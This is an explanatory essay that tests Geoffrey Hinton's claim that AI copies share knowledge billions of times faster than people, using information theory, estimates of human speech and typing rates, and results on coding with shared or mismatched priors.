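# Bits per second as a measure of knowledge sharing between people and between AI systems

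## What is claimed when AI systems are said to share knowledge billions of times faster than people?

People share knowledge mainly through language. Programs that learn, such as the models behind today's chatbots, can also exchange text, but two programs of the same design can send each other the numbers they compute with as well. Engineers measure the rate of any such exchange in bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Estimates for people are tens of bits per second at most, while a fast data link between computers carries trillions.

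The best-known version of the comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He uses it to argue that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones that people cannot overcome, however hard they try. His bit counts are roughly right as descriptions of machinery, but it is much less clear whether they also measure knowledge.

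### How copies of a model pool what they learn

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, also called a parameter, which is a number that sets how much the activity of one unit raises or lowers the activity of the next. Training sets these weights. In a StarTalk podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said a big language model has about a trillion connections and a human brain has roughly 100 trillion.

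In this account, learning means changing the weights a little. In a June 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, also transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton gives the example of a connection that used to give 2.4 "votes" for switching a unit on and now gives 2.5. Suppose two copies of a network, that is, two running instances with identical weights, read different parts of the internet. Learning from what it read would raise this weight by 0.10 in the first copy and lower it by 0.04 in the second. The copies exchange these proposed changes, average them, and both move the weight from 2.4 to 2.43. They do the same for every other weight, so they remain identical, and each has learned from what both read.

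People cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths. Every brain has its own wiring and its own slightly different neurons, so a list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. A pupil instead has to learn by trying to produce the same outputs as the teacher. In 2023, Hinton called this kind of education "a slow and painful process" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk at MIT.

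If the copies average their proposed changes after every step, the result is the same as if a single network had read all the texts together and made one change. It is therefore fair to describe the traffic as signalling within one learner spread over many machines. The natural human counterpart is then the signalling inside one brain, which is also far faster than speech. Hinton instead describes the traffic as communication between many individuals and compares it with conversation. Neither description is wrong, but the size of the speed gap between AI systems and people depends a good deal on which one is used.

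### Where the numbers come from

Hinton's figures change from talk to talk, and the records of the talks differ in quality. He wrote the MIT abstract himself, and presumably also the abstract for his June 2025 Bristol lecture on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. The interview on *The Diary of a CEO* has a third-party transcript. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him from the Big Technology podcast and gives the minute of the video where he makes the remark. The weakest records are two unsigned lecture summaries from early 2026, both published by Stellar Moments under the title *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). The first covers a public lecture in Hobart, Australia, and the second covers one at Queen's University.

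| Occasion | Between people | Between copies of a model | Advantage | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2023 | imitation, no figure | averaged weight changes, no figure | "very efficiently" | abstract, Hinton |
| Bristol, 2 June 2025 | no figure | averaged weights, no figure | millions of times | abstract, University of Bristol |
| *The Diary of a CEO*, 16 June 2025 | about 100 bits a sentence, 10 bits a second | trillions of bits a second | billions of times | transcript, The Singju Post |
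| Big Technology podcast | no figure | about a trillion bits an exchange | no figure | quotation, CEOInterviews |
| Hobart, January 2026 | about 100 bits a sentence | a billion bits | ten million times | summary, Stellar Moments |
| Queen's University, January 2026 | about 100 bits a sentence, 6 bits a word | no figure | billions of times | summary, Stellar Moments |

The figures vary partly because they compare different quantities. On *The Diary of a CEO* Hinton compared rates: "We're lucky if we're transferring, like 10 bits a second", against trillions of bits a second for the machines. That is a ratio of at least a hundred billion, so "billions of times better" is lower than his own numbers imply. In Hobart, if the summary is right, he compared amounts instead of rates. He set a billion bits in one exchange of weights against 100 bits in one sentence, a ratio of ten million. The Hobart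 billion is also hard to reconcile with the trillion connections he usually gives a large model. Either he had a smaller network in mind or the summary contains an error.

The drop from billions to millions is harder to explain that way. The Bristol abstract and the podcast date from the same fortnight, yet the advantages given in them differ by a factor of about a thousand. Hinton probably means all these numbers loosely, to tell a lay audience that the gap covers many powers of ten. That is reasonable in a lecture, but it means the exact factor shouldn't be relied on.

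The figure of a trillion comes from counting connections. On the Big Technology podcast he reasoned that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", or about one bit per connection. Computers commonly store each connection's weight as 16 bits, so one full exchange would send nearer 16 trillion bits, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 trillion bits a second. "Trillions of bits a second" is therefore a fair description of what good hardware can move, ignoring how much of each stored number is redundant.

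Hinton often says that a person lives for about 2 billion seconds, or 63 years. Someone who took in 10 bits every second of that time, asleep or awake, would receive 20 billion bits. A single trillion-bit exchange between copies transfers fifty times as much.

### What a bit count measures

The mathematics behind all these figures comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published in 1948. Shannon measured a message by how many possibilities it rules out. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit because it answers one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits because identifying it takes three such questions, each of which halves the number of remaining options. For *n* equally likely options, the number of bits is log₂ *n*.

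Most real options are not equally likely. An outcome to which the receiver gives probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so likely news carries little and surprising news carries a lot. The entropy is the average over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32, for an average of 0.47 bits a toss. A receiver who knows these odds needs that many bits on average to learn each result, while one who watched the coin land needs none. Entropy therefore depends on what the receiver already knows, and the same words can carry many bits for one listener and none for another.

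"Bit" can mean a unit of information or a binary digit, a single 0 or 1 in a file. A file of a million zeros contains a million binary digits but almost no information, since "a million zeros" describes it completely. Network speeds and file sizes count binary digits, while estimates for human speech, such as 39 bits per second, are meant to measure information, leaving out what a listener could have predicted. Comparing a network speed with a speech rate therefore compares two different quantities, and whether either one measures knowledge is a separate question.

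Channel capacity is the most bits per second that a channel can carry reliably. For example, a line might carry 1,000 binary digits a second but flip one in ten at random. Identifying the flipped digits takes about 0.47 bits of information per digit, which leaves about 0.53 bits per digit for the message, so the capacity is about 530 bits a second. Shannon proved that suitable coding lets a sender get as close as desired to this limit with almost no errors, and that no coding scheme can reliably exceed it.

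None of this depends on what the messages are about. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." A telephone company has to build a line that will carry whatever its customers say, so it needs to know the range of possible messages and how likely each one is. It doesn't need to know whether a given call conveys a cure for a disease or a shopping list. Limiting the theory in this way was very productive, but it means that a figure in bits per second leaves out meaning by design. Anyone who wants to use the figure as a measure of knowledge needs a further argument that accounts for meaning.

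### What language models can send

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates each list using the layer's weights and the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

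A model's weights and activations are both large collections of numbers. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, but the activations depend on the input, so a paragraph about bridges produces different activations from a paragraph about bread. The model stores some activations because it uses earlier text each time it writes a new token. For every token it has read, each layer stores a "key", which the model uses to determine whether that token is relevant now, and a "value", which it uses if so. This store is called the KV cache.

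A model could send several things to another model, the first of which is ordinary text. If the model has 32,000 possible tokens, the number in the summary of the Queen's University lecture, choosing among them takes about 15 bits when all are equally likely. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore carries at most 300 bits. Real sentences carry less, because each word makes some of the following words more likely. Hinton's figures of 6 bits a word and 100 bits a sentence are consistent if the sentence has about 17 words.

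Models can also send activations or a KV cache instead of text, which researchers call latent communication. The sender passes on its internal state after reading something, and the receiver's weights do not change. Finally, copies of a model can send weights or changes to weights, which affect how the receiver handles every later input. Hinton's figure of a trillion bits refers to this last case. It does not directly describe two AI agents with fixed weights working on a task together, which is what many people picture when they hear that AI systems share information faster than people do. It also does not apply to two models with different weights and designs, because the receiver then has no matching connection for each number.

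### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the reasoning from bits to knowledge goes like this:

1. Copies of an AI model exchange bits billions of times faster than people do.
2. The knowledge that reaches a receiver is proportional to the bits that reach it, with the same amount of knowledge per bit for people and for models.
3. So AI systems share knowledge billions of times better than people do.

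Hinton does not state the second premise, which is the one under test. On *The Diary of a CEO* he went straight from trillions of bits a second to "billions of times better than us at sharing information". If "information" there means only bits, he needs no second premise, but then the conclusion just repeats the first step. He is clearly claiming more than that, because in both the MIT and the Bristol abstracts he offered weight sharing as an explanation of why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, and that is a claim about knowledge.

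His own numbers give some reason to doubt that knowledge grows in proportion to the bits shared. In the Bristol abstract, the advantage in sharing is in the millions and the advantage in knowing is in the thousands, so the first is about a thousand times the second. He called the sharing advantage "one reason" for the knowledge advantage, and other limits could account for the difference, such as the amount of text available or a model having about 1% as many connections as a brain.

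The second premise can be put as a small formula. Write *R* for a rate in bits per second and *c* for the knowledge that each bit brings. Then the true advantage of the machines is

(*R* of AI ÷ *R* of people) × (*c* of AI ÷ *c* of people)

and the argument sets the second factor to one. Suppose that a bit of weight traffic brings a ten-millionth as much knowledge as a bit of conversation. A speed advantage of a hundred billion then shrinks to ten thousand, which is still large but a different sort of claim. The factor could also be greater than one, if a bit sent between machines does more for its receiver than a bit of speech does.

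*c* is probably not constant even among machines. When copies of a model average their weight changes, each copy receives one averaged number per weight, whether two copies take part or ten thousand. The number of bits received is the same, but with ten thousand copies those bits reflect five thousand times as much reading. Because extra reading has diminishing returns, the gain in knowledge is surely much less than five thousandfold, but it is almost certainly more than zero.

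"How much was shared" can refer to three quantities, which can differ even in simple cases. Channel capacity is a property of the link, regardless of what anyone sends over it. The information in a message depends on what the receiver already knew or expected. Knowledge transfer is the improvement in what the receiver can do because of the message's content, so it also depends on how well the receiver can understand and use that content.

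A link that carries a billion bits per second could be used to send three different files. The first is an exact copy of a file that the receiver already has and expects. It takes a second to send, gives the receiver no information and doesn't change what the receiver can do. The second contains a billion random bits. It also takes a second, and by Shannon's measure it carries as much information as a file of that length can, because the receiver could not have predicted any of it, but it doesn't let the receiver do anything new either. The third contains the six-digit combination of a safe. It takes a tiny fraction of a second, carries about 20 bits of information, and lets the receiver open the safe.

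Hinton's trillions sit closest to channel capacity. His conclusion is about knowledge transfer.

### What depends on the answer

Some people hope that cognitive enhancement, through drugs, genetics or brain implants, could keep human researchers competitive with AI. If knowledge is proportional to bits, enhancement would barely help human teams close the gap in sharing knowledge. Someone who could speak and listen a hundred times faster than Hinton's 10 bits a second would reach 1,000, and AI copies exchanging a trillion bits a second would still be a billion times faster. Hiring more people would not help either, because each person would still take in information at the same rate.

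If the second premise fails, the outlook for such teams depends on factors other than communication speed. Two specialists who have worked together for years can settle a question in a sentence, largely because of what both already know. Enhancement that improved their understanding, or let them check ideas faster, might then matter a great deal even if they talked no faster. Human teams might still not keep up, because AI systems may think faster as well as communicate faster, and a team can lose just by thinking more slowly.

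Faster sharing may also affect whether AI systems remain separate at all. In *Mindmeld*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that whether entities stay individuals or join into a "superorganism" depends above all on communication bandwidth and copy fidelity, the accuracy with which one can reproduce what is in another. He applies this to cells, organisms, companies and empires as well as AI. In his view, communication at some point becomes a melding of minds. Since AI systems differ from people by many powers of ten in both bandwidth and fidelity, he thinks it quite plausible that they will tend to merge if left alone.

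Copies that average their weights at every step suit Gietelink Oldenziel's argument well, since they are identical by design and calling them many is already awkward. The case is weaker for agents with different weights or different jobs, and he sees part of the difficulty himself. He gives 39 bits per second for speech and 10 trillion for the best fibre-optic cables, but calls the cable figure "probably a wild overestimate" for communication between AIs. He suggests that the tighter limits are how well activations carry over from one system to another, which training might improve, and how much information a system can process, which he guesses is in the range of megabits. The cable figure is more than 250 billion times the speed of speech, while one megabit per second is about 26,000 times. He does not say how much bandwidth it takes for two minds to become one, so it is unclear whether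 a factor of 26,000 would be enough.

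## How are the human figures of 10 and 39 bits per second obtained?

Hinton puts conversation at 10 bits a second, and Gietelink Oldenziel puts speech at 39. Both figures also appear in research on human behaviour. For speech and typing, researchers measure how many units a person produces each second, estimate how many bits each unit carries, and multiply the two. Counting the units is fairly easy, but estimating the bits in each one requires a way of predicting what comes next, and the estimate depends heavily on how good the prediction is.

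### Syllables in 17 languages

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages, from nine families in Europe and Asia, reading aloud versions of the same 15 short texts. The speakers practised each text first, and the researchers timed a second or third reading. The researchers cut out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds and counted syllables as a dictionary gives them, so "probably" has three even if the speaker drops one. The average was 6.63 syllables a second, and individual speakers' averages ranged from about 4.3 to 9.1.

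To find the number of bits in a syllable, the researchers used large collections of written text, separate from the recordings. They worked out how often each syllable follows each other syllable inside a word. That gives a conditional entropy, which is the average number of bits it takes to identify a syllable for someone who already knows the one before it:

H = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂(1/*p*(*y* | *x*))

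Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share of all syllable pairs in which *x* comes first and *y* second, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the syllable after *x* is *y*. The first syllable of a word has no syllable before it in the word, so the calculation for that syllable uses only the fact that a word is starting.

Information per syllable ranges from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organisation CNRS, equates 5 bits with a choice among 32 possible syllables and 8 bits with a choice among 256. Languages actually have many more syllables than this, with almost 7,000 distinct ones in English, but speakers use a small number of them most of the time.

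Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gives an average of 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10, so roughly two thirds of the readings fall between 34 and 44. Languages that carry less information per syllable tend to be spoken faster (the correlation between bits per syllable and speaking rate is −0.71), which makes languages more alike in bits per second than in syllables per second. The effect is moderate, as the standard deviation is 13% of the average for bits per second and 17.3% for syllables per second. Individual speakers differ in bit rate about as much as languages do.

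Coupé and colleagues used texts with the same content in every language, so they could compare how many syllables each language needed to express it. Languages with more bits per syllable needed fewer syllables, with a correlation of 0.91. Among human languages, then, bits per syllable is a good guide to how much of a story a syllable conveys. This gives some support to treating bits as a measure of content, though only when the senders and receivers are all fluent people and the texts are all of one ordinary kind.

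### Actions that matter to a task

The figure of 10 comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which estimates the information rate of human behaviour in general, not only speech. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister are neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology. They imagine an observer who asks what a person will do in the next second. The observer lists the possible actions, gives each a probability, and computes the entropy of those probabilities.

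The trouble is deciding when two actions are different. If someone scratches a toe, the observer could record the movement to the nearest centimetre or the nearest micron, and finer measurement yields more possible actions and therefore more bits. Zheng and Meister solve this by giving the person a task. Only differences that matter to the task make two actions distinct, and all other variation is noise. They write the information rate as

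*I* = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *C*)

where H(*A*) is the observer's uncertainty about the next second of action, and H(*A* | *C*) is the uncertainty left for an observer who also knows the full context, including the task. When the person makes no errors, the context settles every action that counts, the second term is zero, and the rate is just H(*A*).

Their main example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute. With five characters to a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits and the typist would run at 47 bits a second. But English is predictable enough that a reader who sees "the next let" can fill in the rest of the word. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English has only about 1 bit per character once a reader can use the preceding text, so 10 keystrokes a second carry about 10 bits. In The Transmitter's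 interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That also gives about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Typists depend on this predictability, since their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters. The force and exact timing of a keystroke aren't counted, because they don't change the text.

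The other estimates in the article come from the same reasoning. Some of them are:

| Task | What Zheng and Meister count | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Following a talk in English | about 13 characters a second, 1 bit each | 13 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | one of 2⁶⁵ positions in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
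| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | one of 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

The cube is evidence that slow fingers alone do not explain the typist's low rate. A blindfold solver studies the cube before solving it without looking, so the inspection time includes none of the solving moves. Yet the rate during inspection is close to the typist's. The memory contests support the same conclusion, although they test how fast people can store arbitrary material as well as how fast they can take it in.

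The figure of 10 bits per second is a round number for estimates that range from about 5 to 50 in the article's full list. The article describes these estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, but at least one seems less accurate than that. For the video game Tetris, it assumes 36 equally likely placements for each piece and three to four pieces a second, and reports about 7 bits per second. Choosing among 36 placements takes 5.2 bits, so the result should be between 16 and 21 bits per second. This makes little difference to the article's argument, which concerns factors of millions.

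More importantly, these are mostly record performances. A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). By the same method, that is about 4 bits a second. The figure of 10 is better read as roughly the ceiling for expert performance than as people's ordinary rate.

Zheng and Meister contrast their figure of 10 bits per second with the capacity of the human eye. A single light-detecting cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The typist's brain selects 10 bits per second from this input. Even within one person, the rate differs by a factor of about 100 million depending on whether one counts what the hardware can transmit or what the task uses. Hinton's comparison of people with machines mixes these two kinds of count.

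### Why speech comes out at 39 or at 13

Both studies cover speech, so comparing their figures for it can show where the gap comes from. Zheng and Meister use 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narrating an instructional presentation, and get 13 bits a second, a third of the 39 that Coupé and colleagues report.

Part of the difference is speed. If English words average about one and a half syllables, 160 words a minute is 4 syllables a second. The recorded readers averaged 6.63 after the researchers removed longer pauses, which is about 1.7 times as fast. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from the bits per syllable. Dividing 39.15 bits per second by 6.63 syllables per second gives 5.9 bits per syllable, while 1 bit per character gives only 3.3. The split is rough because it compares an average over 17 languages with an estimate for English alone.

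The difference in bits per syllable comes from how much context is used to predict the speech. Coupé and colleagues predict each syllable only from the previous one in the same word, so their estimate ignores all earlier words. It doesn't account for the fact that "peanut butter and" probably leads to "jelly", or that a story about a train will keep mentioning trains. Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character assumes a reader who has followed the text so far and can use grammar, subject matter and common sense. Such a reader finds much less of the same speech surprising, which lowers the number of bits per syllable.

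Coupé and colleagues write that a wider context would refine their estimate, but they leave that to future work because it would take them from the encoding of speech into the harder problem of quantifying meaning. They chose a crude predictor partly because they could apply it to every language in the same way, which allowed them to compare languages. Zheng and Meister point out that the figure of 39 still includes much of the redundancy of language, and they consider it close enough to their own rough estimate of 10.

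So a bit rate for speech is incomplete without the predictor it assumes. A standard digital telephone line, which uses no predictor, carries a voice as 64,000 binary digits per second, about 1,600 times the figure of 39. Someone who knows a speech by heart can predict every word and receives almost no bits from hearing it again. The figures of 39 and 13 lie between these extremes, and neither describes a particular listener. The 39 assumes a listener who knows only which syllables tend to follow which, and the 13 assumes Shannon's general reader, who lacks much of what a friend of the speaker would know.

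### Fewer bits and better understanding

If the number of bits depends on how well the listener predicts, a listener receives fewer bits as their predictions improve. Suppose a beginner knows the 7,000 or so syllables of English but doesn't know which are common, and so treats them all as equally likely. Each syllable then carries 12.8 bits, and at 6.63 syllables a second the beginner receives 85 bits a second while understanding nothing. Once the learner knows which syllables tend to follow which, the rate is about 39. A fluent listener who understands the whole conversation at the same speaking speed receives about 22, roughly a quarter of the beginner's rate.

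The number of bits a word carries also depends on how well the listener knows the subject. When a cardiologist describes a case to a colleague, the colleague can guess many of the words. If the colleague gives a technical term a probability of one half, it carries 1 bit for them. A patient's relative who gives it one chance in a thousand receives about 10 bits, but may learn less from it because they don't know what it means.

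A low rate isn't a sign of good communication either. The colleague might receive few bits because the case is routine and there is nothing to learn. The number of bits falls when listeners know the language and the subject well, but it also falls when they already know the news. To tell which is the cause, someone has to check what the listener can do afterwards. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on brain implants, notes that a few words can draw on a lot of shared knowledge, so a listener who receives few bits may still have a rich understanding.

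### What the counts leave out, and what they include

Both figures leave out most of what people convey besides words. The speech figure counts syllables as a dictionary lists them, without sarcasm, hesitation or emphasis, though it does treat different tones as different syllables in languages such as Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes one word from another. The speakers read prepared texts aloud, so the recordings also lack gestures, questions and the adjustments a speaker makes on seeing a puzzled face. The typing figure counts only letters.

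Implied meaning is even harder to count. Someone asked how a job interview went may answer "The building was lovely." The bit count covers only the remark about the building, but the listener learns that the interview went badly. In principle, a good enough model of the listener could assign bits to the implication too, but neither study does this. Coupé and colleagues expect their trade-off between speed and density to weaken in very informal talk, where listeners rely heavily on context.

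The counts also include much information that teaches nobody anything. A speaker may say "begin" or "start", "sofa" or "couch", and each such choice can add as much as one bit to the count. A shopping list of ten items can come in any of 3,628,800 orders, so if all orders are equally likely, the order alone carries nearly 22 bits. That is about two seconds' worth at Zheng and Meister's rate, but it is useless to the shopper. Memory contests are an extreme example, since the 226 bits in a shuffled deck teach a person only the order of 52 cards.

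Zheng and Meister's method could in principle ignore irrelevant wording, because it treats variation that doesn't matter to the task as noise. A typist's task is to reproduce the letters, so every letter counts. For someone listening to traffic news, the task might be to learn which of eight roads is closed. The answer is worth 3 bits however the newsreader phrases it, so if the sentence takes three seconds, the useful rate is 1 bit a second. For speech, Zheng and Meister instead count the letters, as they do for the typist, so their figure of 13 bits a second measures the transmission of the wording. Defining the task for conversation in general seems hard, because people often don't know in advance what they hope to learn.

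### Movements that nobody chooses

The most prominent criticism of the estimate of 10 bits per second is that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and a co-author, Pruszynski, later made the case in a published comment. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput.

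Jiang illustrates what the rate leaves out with the example of solving a Rubik's cube. The solver makes only a few high-level decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn also requires the fingers to find their positions, keep a stable grip and correct their pressure by touch. These adjustments are fast and precise, but they add nothing to the rate because they only carry out a choice already made.

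Zheng and Meister do have evidence on movement, from experiments that Paul Fitts began in the 1950s. His subjects moved their forearms rapidly between small targets and reached 10 to 12 bits per second. Long before this dispute, *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) argued that Fitts's approach systematically underestimates the capacity of the human motor system, which has 640 muscles and 200 to 300 joints and can control some of them separately. Fitts scored only how well the arm hit a target, not what the rest of the body was doing.

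The original article's answers to objections don't cover balance or grip. One objection is that the brain absorbs far more from its surroundings than a person can report. In response, the article cites experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual wiring adapted to a world in which edges covered 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, and describing that change takes only about 2 bits. This is a reasonable reply about unconscious learning, at least for simple features like orientation.

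Still, there may be less disagreement than it seems. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles sensory and motor signals at extremely high rates, from an "inner brain", which makes decisions using a few bits. They also acknowledge that their list omits activities such as dancing, for which a rate would be hard to define. Sauerbrei called their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. His criticism does hold against their broader wording, which applies the limit of 10 bits per second to motor function along with everything else, but it doesn't undermine the figure for deliberate choices, including choosing what to say.

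Most of the motor signals left out of the count don't matter for sharing knowledge, such as the corrections that keep a speaker upright, which don't communicate anything. But some do convey something to other people. Tone of voice and facial expression depend on fine movements that speakers mostly don't plan, and an apprentice can learn things from watching a craftsman's hands that the craftsman could not put into words. Nobody knows how many bits pass this way, but even if it were a hundred times as many as pass in words, AI systems would still be far ahead in raw speed.

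## How can a short message convey more than its length suggests?

A cardiologist who takes an hour to explain a case to a patient's family may need only a few sentences with a colleague. What a sender and a receiver both know or expect beforehand is their shared prior. Information theory shows exactly how much a shared prior can shorten a message, and the limits of what a short message can do.

### Leaving out what the receiver already has

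If *X* is what the sender wants to convey and *Y* is what the receiver already knows, the average number of bits the receiver still needs is the conditional entropy H(*X*|*Y*). Coupé and colleagues computed the same kind of quantity for a syllable given the one before it. H(*X*|*Y*) is zero when *Y* completely determines *X*, so the sender doesn't need to send anything. If *Y* is unrelated to *X*, the sender has to send everything.

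A sender who can see *Y* reaches this minimum by skipping whatever *Y* already contains. But people rarely know exactly what someone else knows. In 1973, the information theorists David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved that a sender can reach the same minimum without seeing *Y*, as long as the sender knows how *X* and *Y* tend to be related.

Suppose the sender has a string of three binary digits, such as 101, and the receiver has a string that differs from it in at most one place. The receiver can then narrow the sender's string to four candidates, the receiver's own string and the three that differ from it in one place. If all four are equally likely, choosing among them takes 2 bits. A sender who could see the receiver's string would use the 2 bits to say which digit differs, if any.

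A sender who can't see the receiver's string also needs only 2 bits. The two parties agree in advance to sort the eight possible strings into four pairs of opposites: 000 with 111, 001 with 110, 010 with 101, and 011 with 100. The sender then says which pair contains its string. If the receiver holds 100 and learns that the sender's string is 010 or 101, it must be 101, because the sender's and receiver's strings differ in at most one place and 010 differs from 100 in two. This works for every string, since the two members of a pair differ in all three places, so only one of them can be within one place of the receiver's string.

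A note that reads "ask J.B." can be enough to identify one person. Thousands of people have those initials, but the reader probably works with only one of them, and the writer can rely on that without a list of the reader's colleagues.

Slepian and Wolf's theorem covers long runs of correlated pairs, each drawn independently of the others with the same known probabilities, and it allows a chance of error that shrinks as the runs get longer. Conversation fits these conditions less well, because people mostly say a thing once and have only a rough idea of what the listener expects.

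### The cost of misjudging the receiver

An efficient code makes each message as long as the information it carries, which is log₂(1/*q*) bits if the code's designer assigned probability *q* to the outcome. A hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 2 therefore takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. If the designer assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 to a hypothesis that is true half the time, the code wastes 9 bits each time the hypothesis is true.

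When outcomes really occur with probabilities *p* and the code suits probabilities *q*, the average message length is

H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*), where D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

The relative entropy, D(*p*‖*q*), is zero only when the model is right. In the example, "true" and "false" are equally likely. "True" takes 10 bits and "false" takes almost none, provided that the sender packs many answers into one long message, so the average is about 5 bits per answer. The right model would average 1 bit, and the relative entropy is the difference, about 4 bits.

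When sender and receiver use the same wrong model, messages tend to be longer than necessary, but the receiver still decodes them correctly. A lecturer who tells a room of surgeons where the heart is wastes their time, but nobody misunderstands. The problem is worse when sender and receiver have different expectations and don't know how they differ, because the receiver may misinterpret the message.

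### When two people only roughly agree

In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) worked out how much longer messages become when the speaker and listener have different priors. They begin with two people whose priors are identical. Both could rank every possible thought from most to least likely, and the speaker could say "17" to mean the 17th thought on the list. Hardly any scheme could be shorter, but it is very fragile, because if the listener's list has one extra thought near the top, every number below that point refers to the wrong thought.

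Their more robust scheme assumes only that the priors are α-close, meaning that the probabilities the two people assign to any given meaning differ by at most a factor of α. Both people have the same dictionary, which gives each meaning one expression of every length. The shorter an expression is, the more meanings share it. The speaker picks the shortest expression for which they consider the intended meaning more than α² times as likely as any other meaning with that expression. The listener then chooses the meaning they consider most likely among those that share the expression. The margin has to be α² because the listener may think the intended meaning up to α times less likely than the speaker does, and a rival meaning up to α times more likely.

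On average this takes at most H(*p*) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits, where α is the largest factor by which the two people's probabilities differ. If they differ by up to a factor of two, the message needs at most 4 bits beyond H(*p*). If they differ by up to a factor of 1,024, it needs at most 22 extra bits, or about two seconds of talk at Hinton's 10 bits a second. The limit on extra bits is the same whether the speaker's idea is simple or complicated.

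Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, proved that no scheme can do much better if the listener must always be right. Allowing a 1% error rate helps a little, reducing the extra length from 22 bits to about 18 when the factor α is 1,024. They also explain that relative entropy, though it seems the obvious measure of the extra length, is the wrong one here because the speaker doesn't know what the listener expects and has to choose an expression that would work for every listener within the factor α.

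Two-way conversation brings the number of bits needed back down to roughly the relative entropy, because the listener can tell the speaker when to stop. People often do this. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) quotes a speaker who can't remember a woman's name and describes her as the tall redhead who lives across the street from Larry, then as the one who drove him to work one day. The listener breaks in with "Oh Gina!" and the description ends there. A writer gets no such signal, so they have to include enough detail for the least informed reader they care about.

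Juba and colleagues interpret α as the breadth of the audience, small for a paper addressed to one's own field and larger for an interdisciplinary one. The extra message length grows only with the logarithm of α, so a message to outsiders needn't be much longer, provided they give the intended meaning at least some probability. A patient's relative who has never heard of a heart valve gives a valve defect no probability at all, rather than one 1,000 times lower than the cardiologist's, so no value of α is large enough and the cardiologist has to teach the idea first.

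### Few bits, large effects

A message of *m* binary digits has 2ᵐ possible forms, so it can lead a given receiver to at most 2ᵐ different conclusions. It therefore conveys at most *m* bits of information on average, however much the receiver already knows. A shared prior reduces the number of bits needed to convey a piece of news, but it doesn't raise this limit.

A binary digit can carry at most one bit of information on average, but a particular digit can carry more. Suppose a friend promises to send a 1 if some hypothesis is true and a 0 if it is false, and the receiver thinks the hypothesis has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being true. A 1 would give the receiver 10 bits of information. But the friend will send a 0 on 1,023 of every 1,024 such occasions, and each 0 gives only about 0.001 bits, so the average is about 0.01 bits per digit.

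The effect of a message isn't limited by its length, because the message can select among things the receiver can already construct. If a mathematician stuck on a theorem has 16 approaches in mind that seem equally promising, a colleague's hint to "use induction on the number of edges" conveys 4 bits. The mathematician may then write a ten-page proof of perhaps 30,000 characters, or about 30,000 bits at Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character. The hint only picked one of the 16 approaches, and it wouldn't help someone who had never heard of induction.

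Suppose the colleague instead reads out 20 random seven-digit telephone numbers. The list carries about 465 bits, more than a hundred times as many as the hint, and lets the mathematician call 20 strangers. The mathematician can't work out any of the digits from what they already know, so the colleague has to supply every one.

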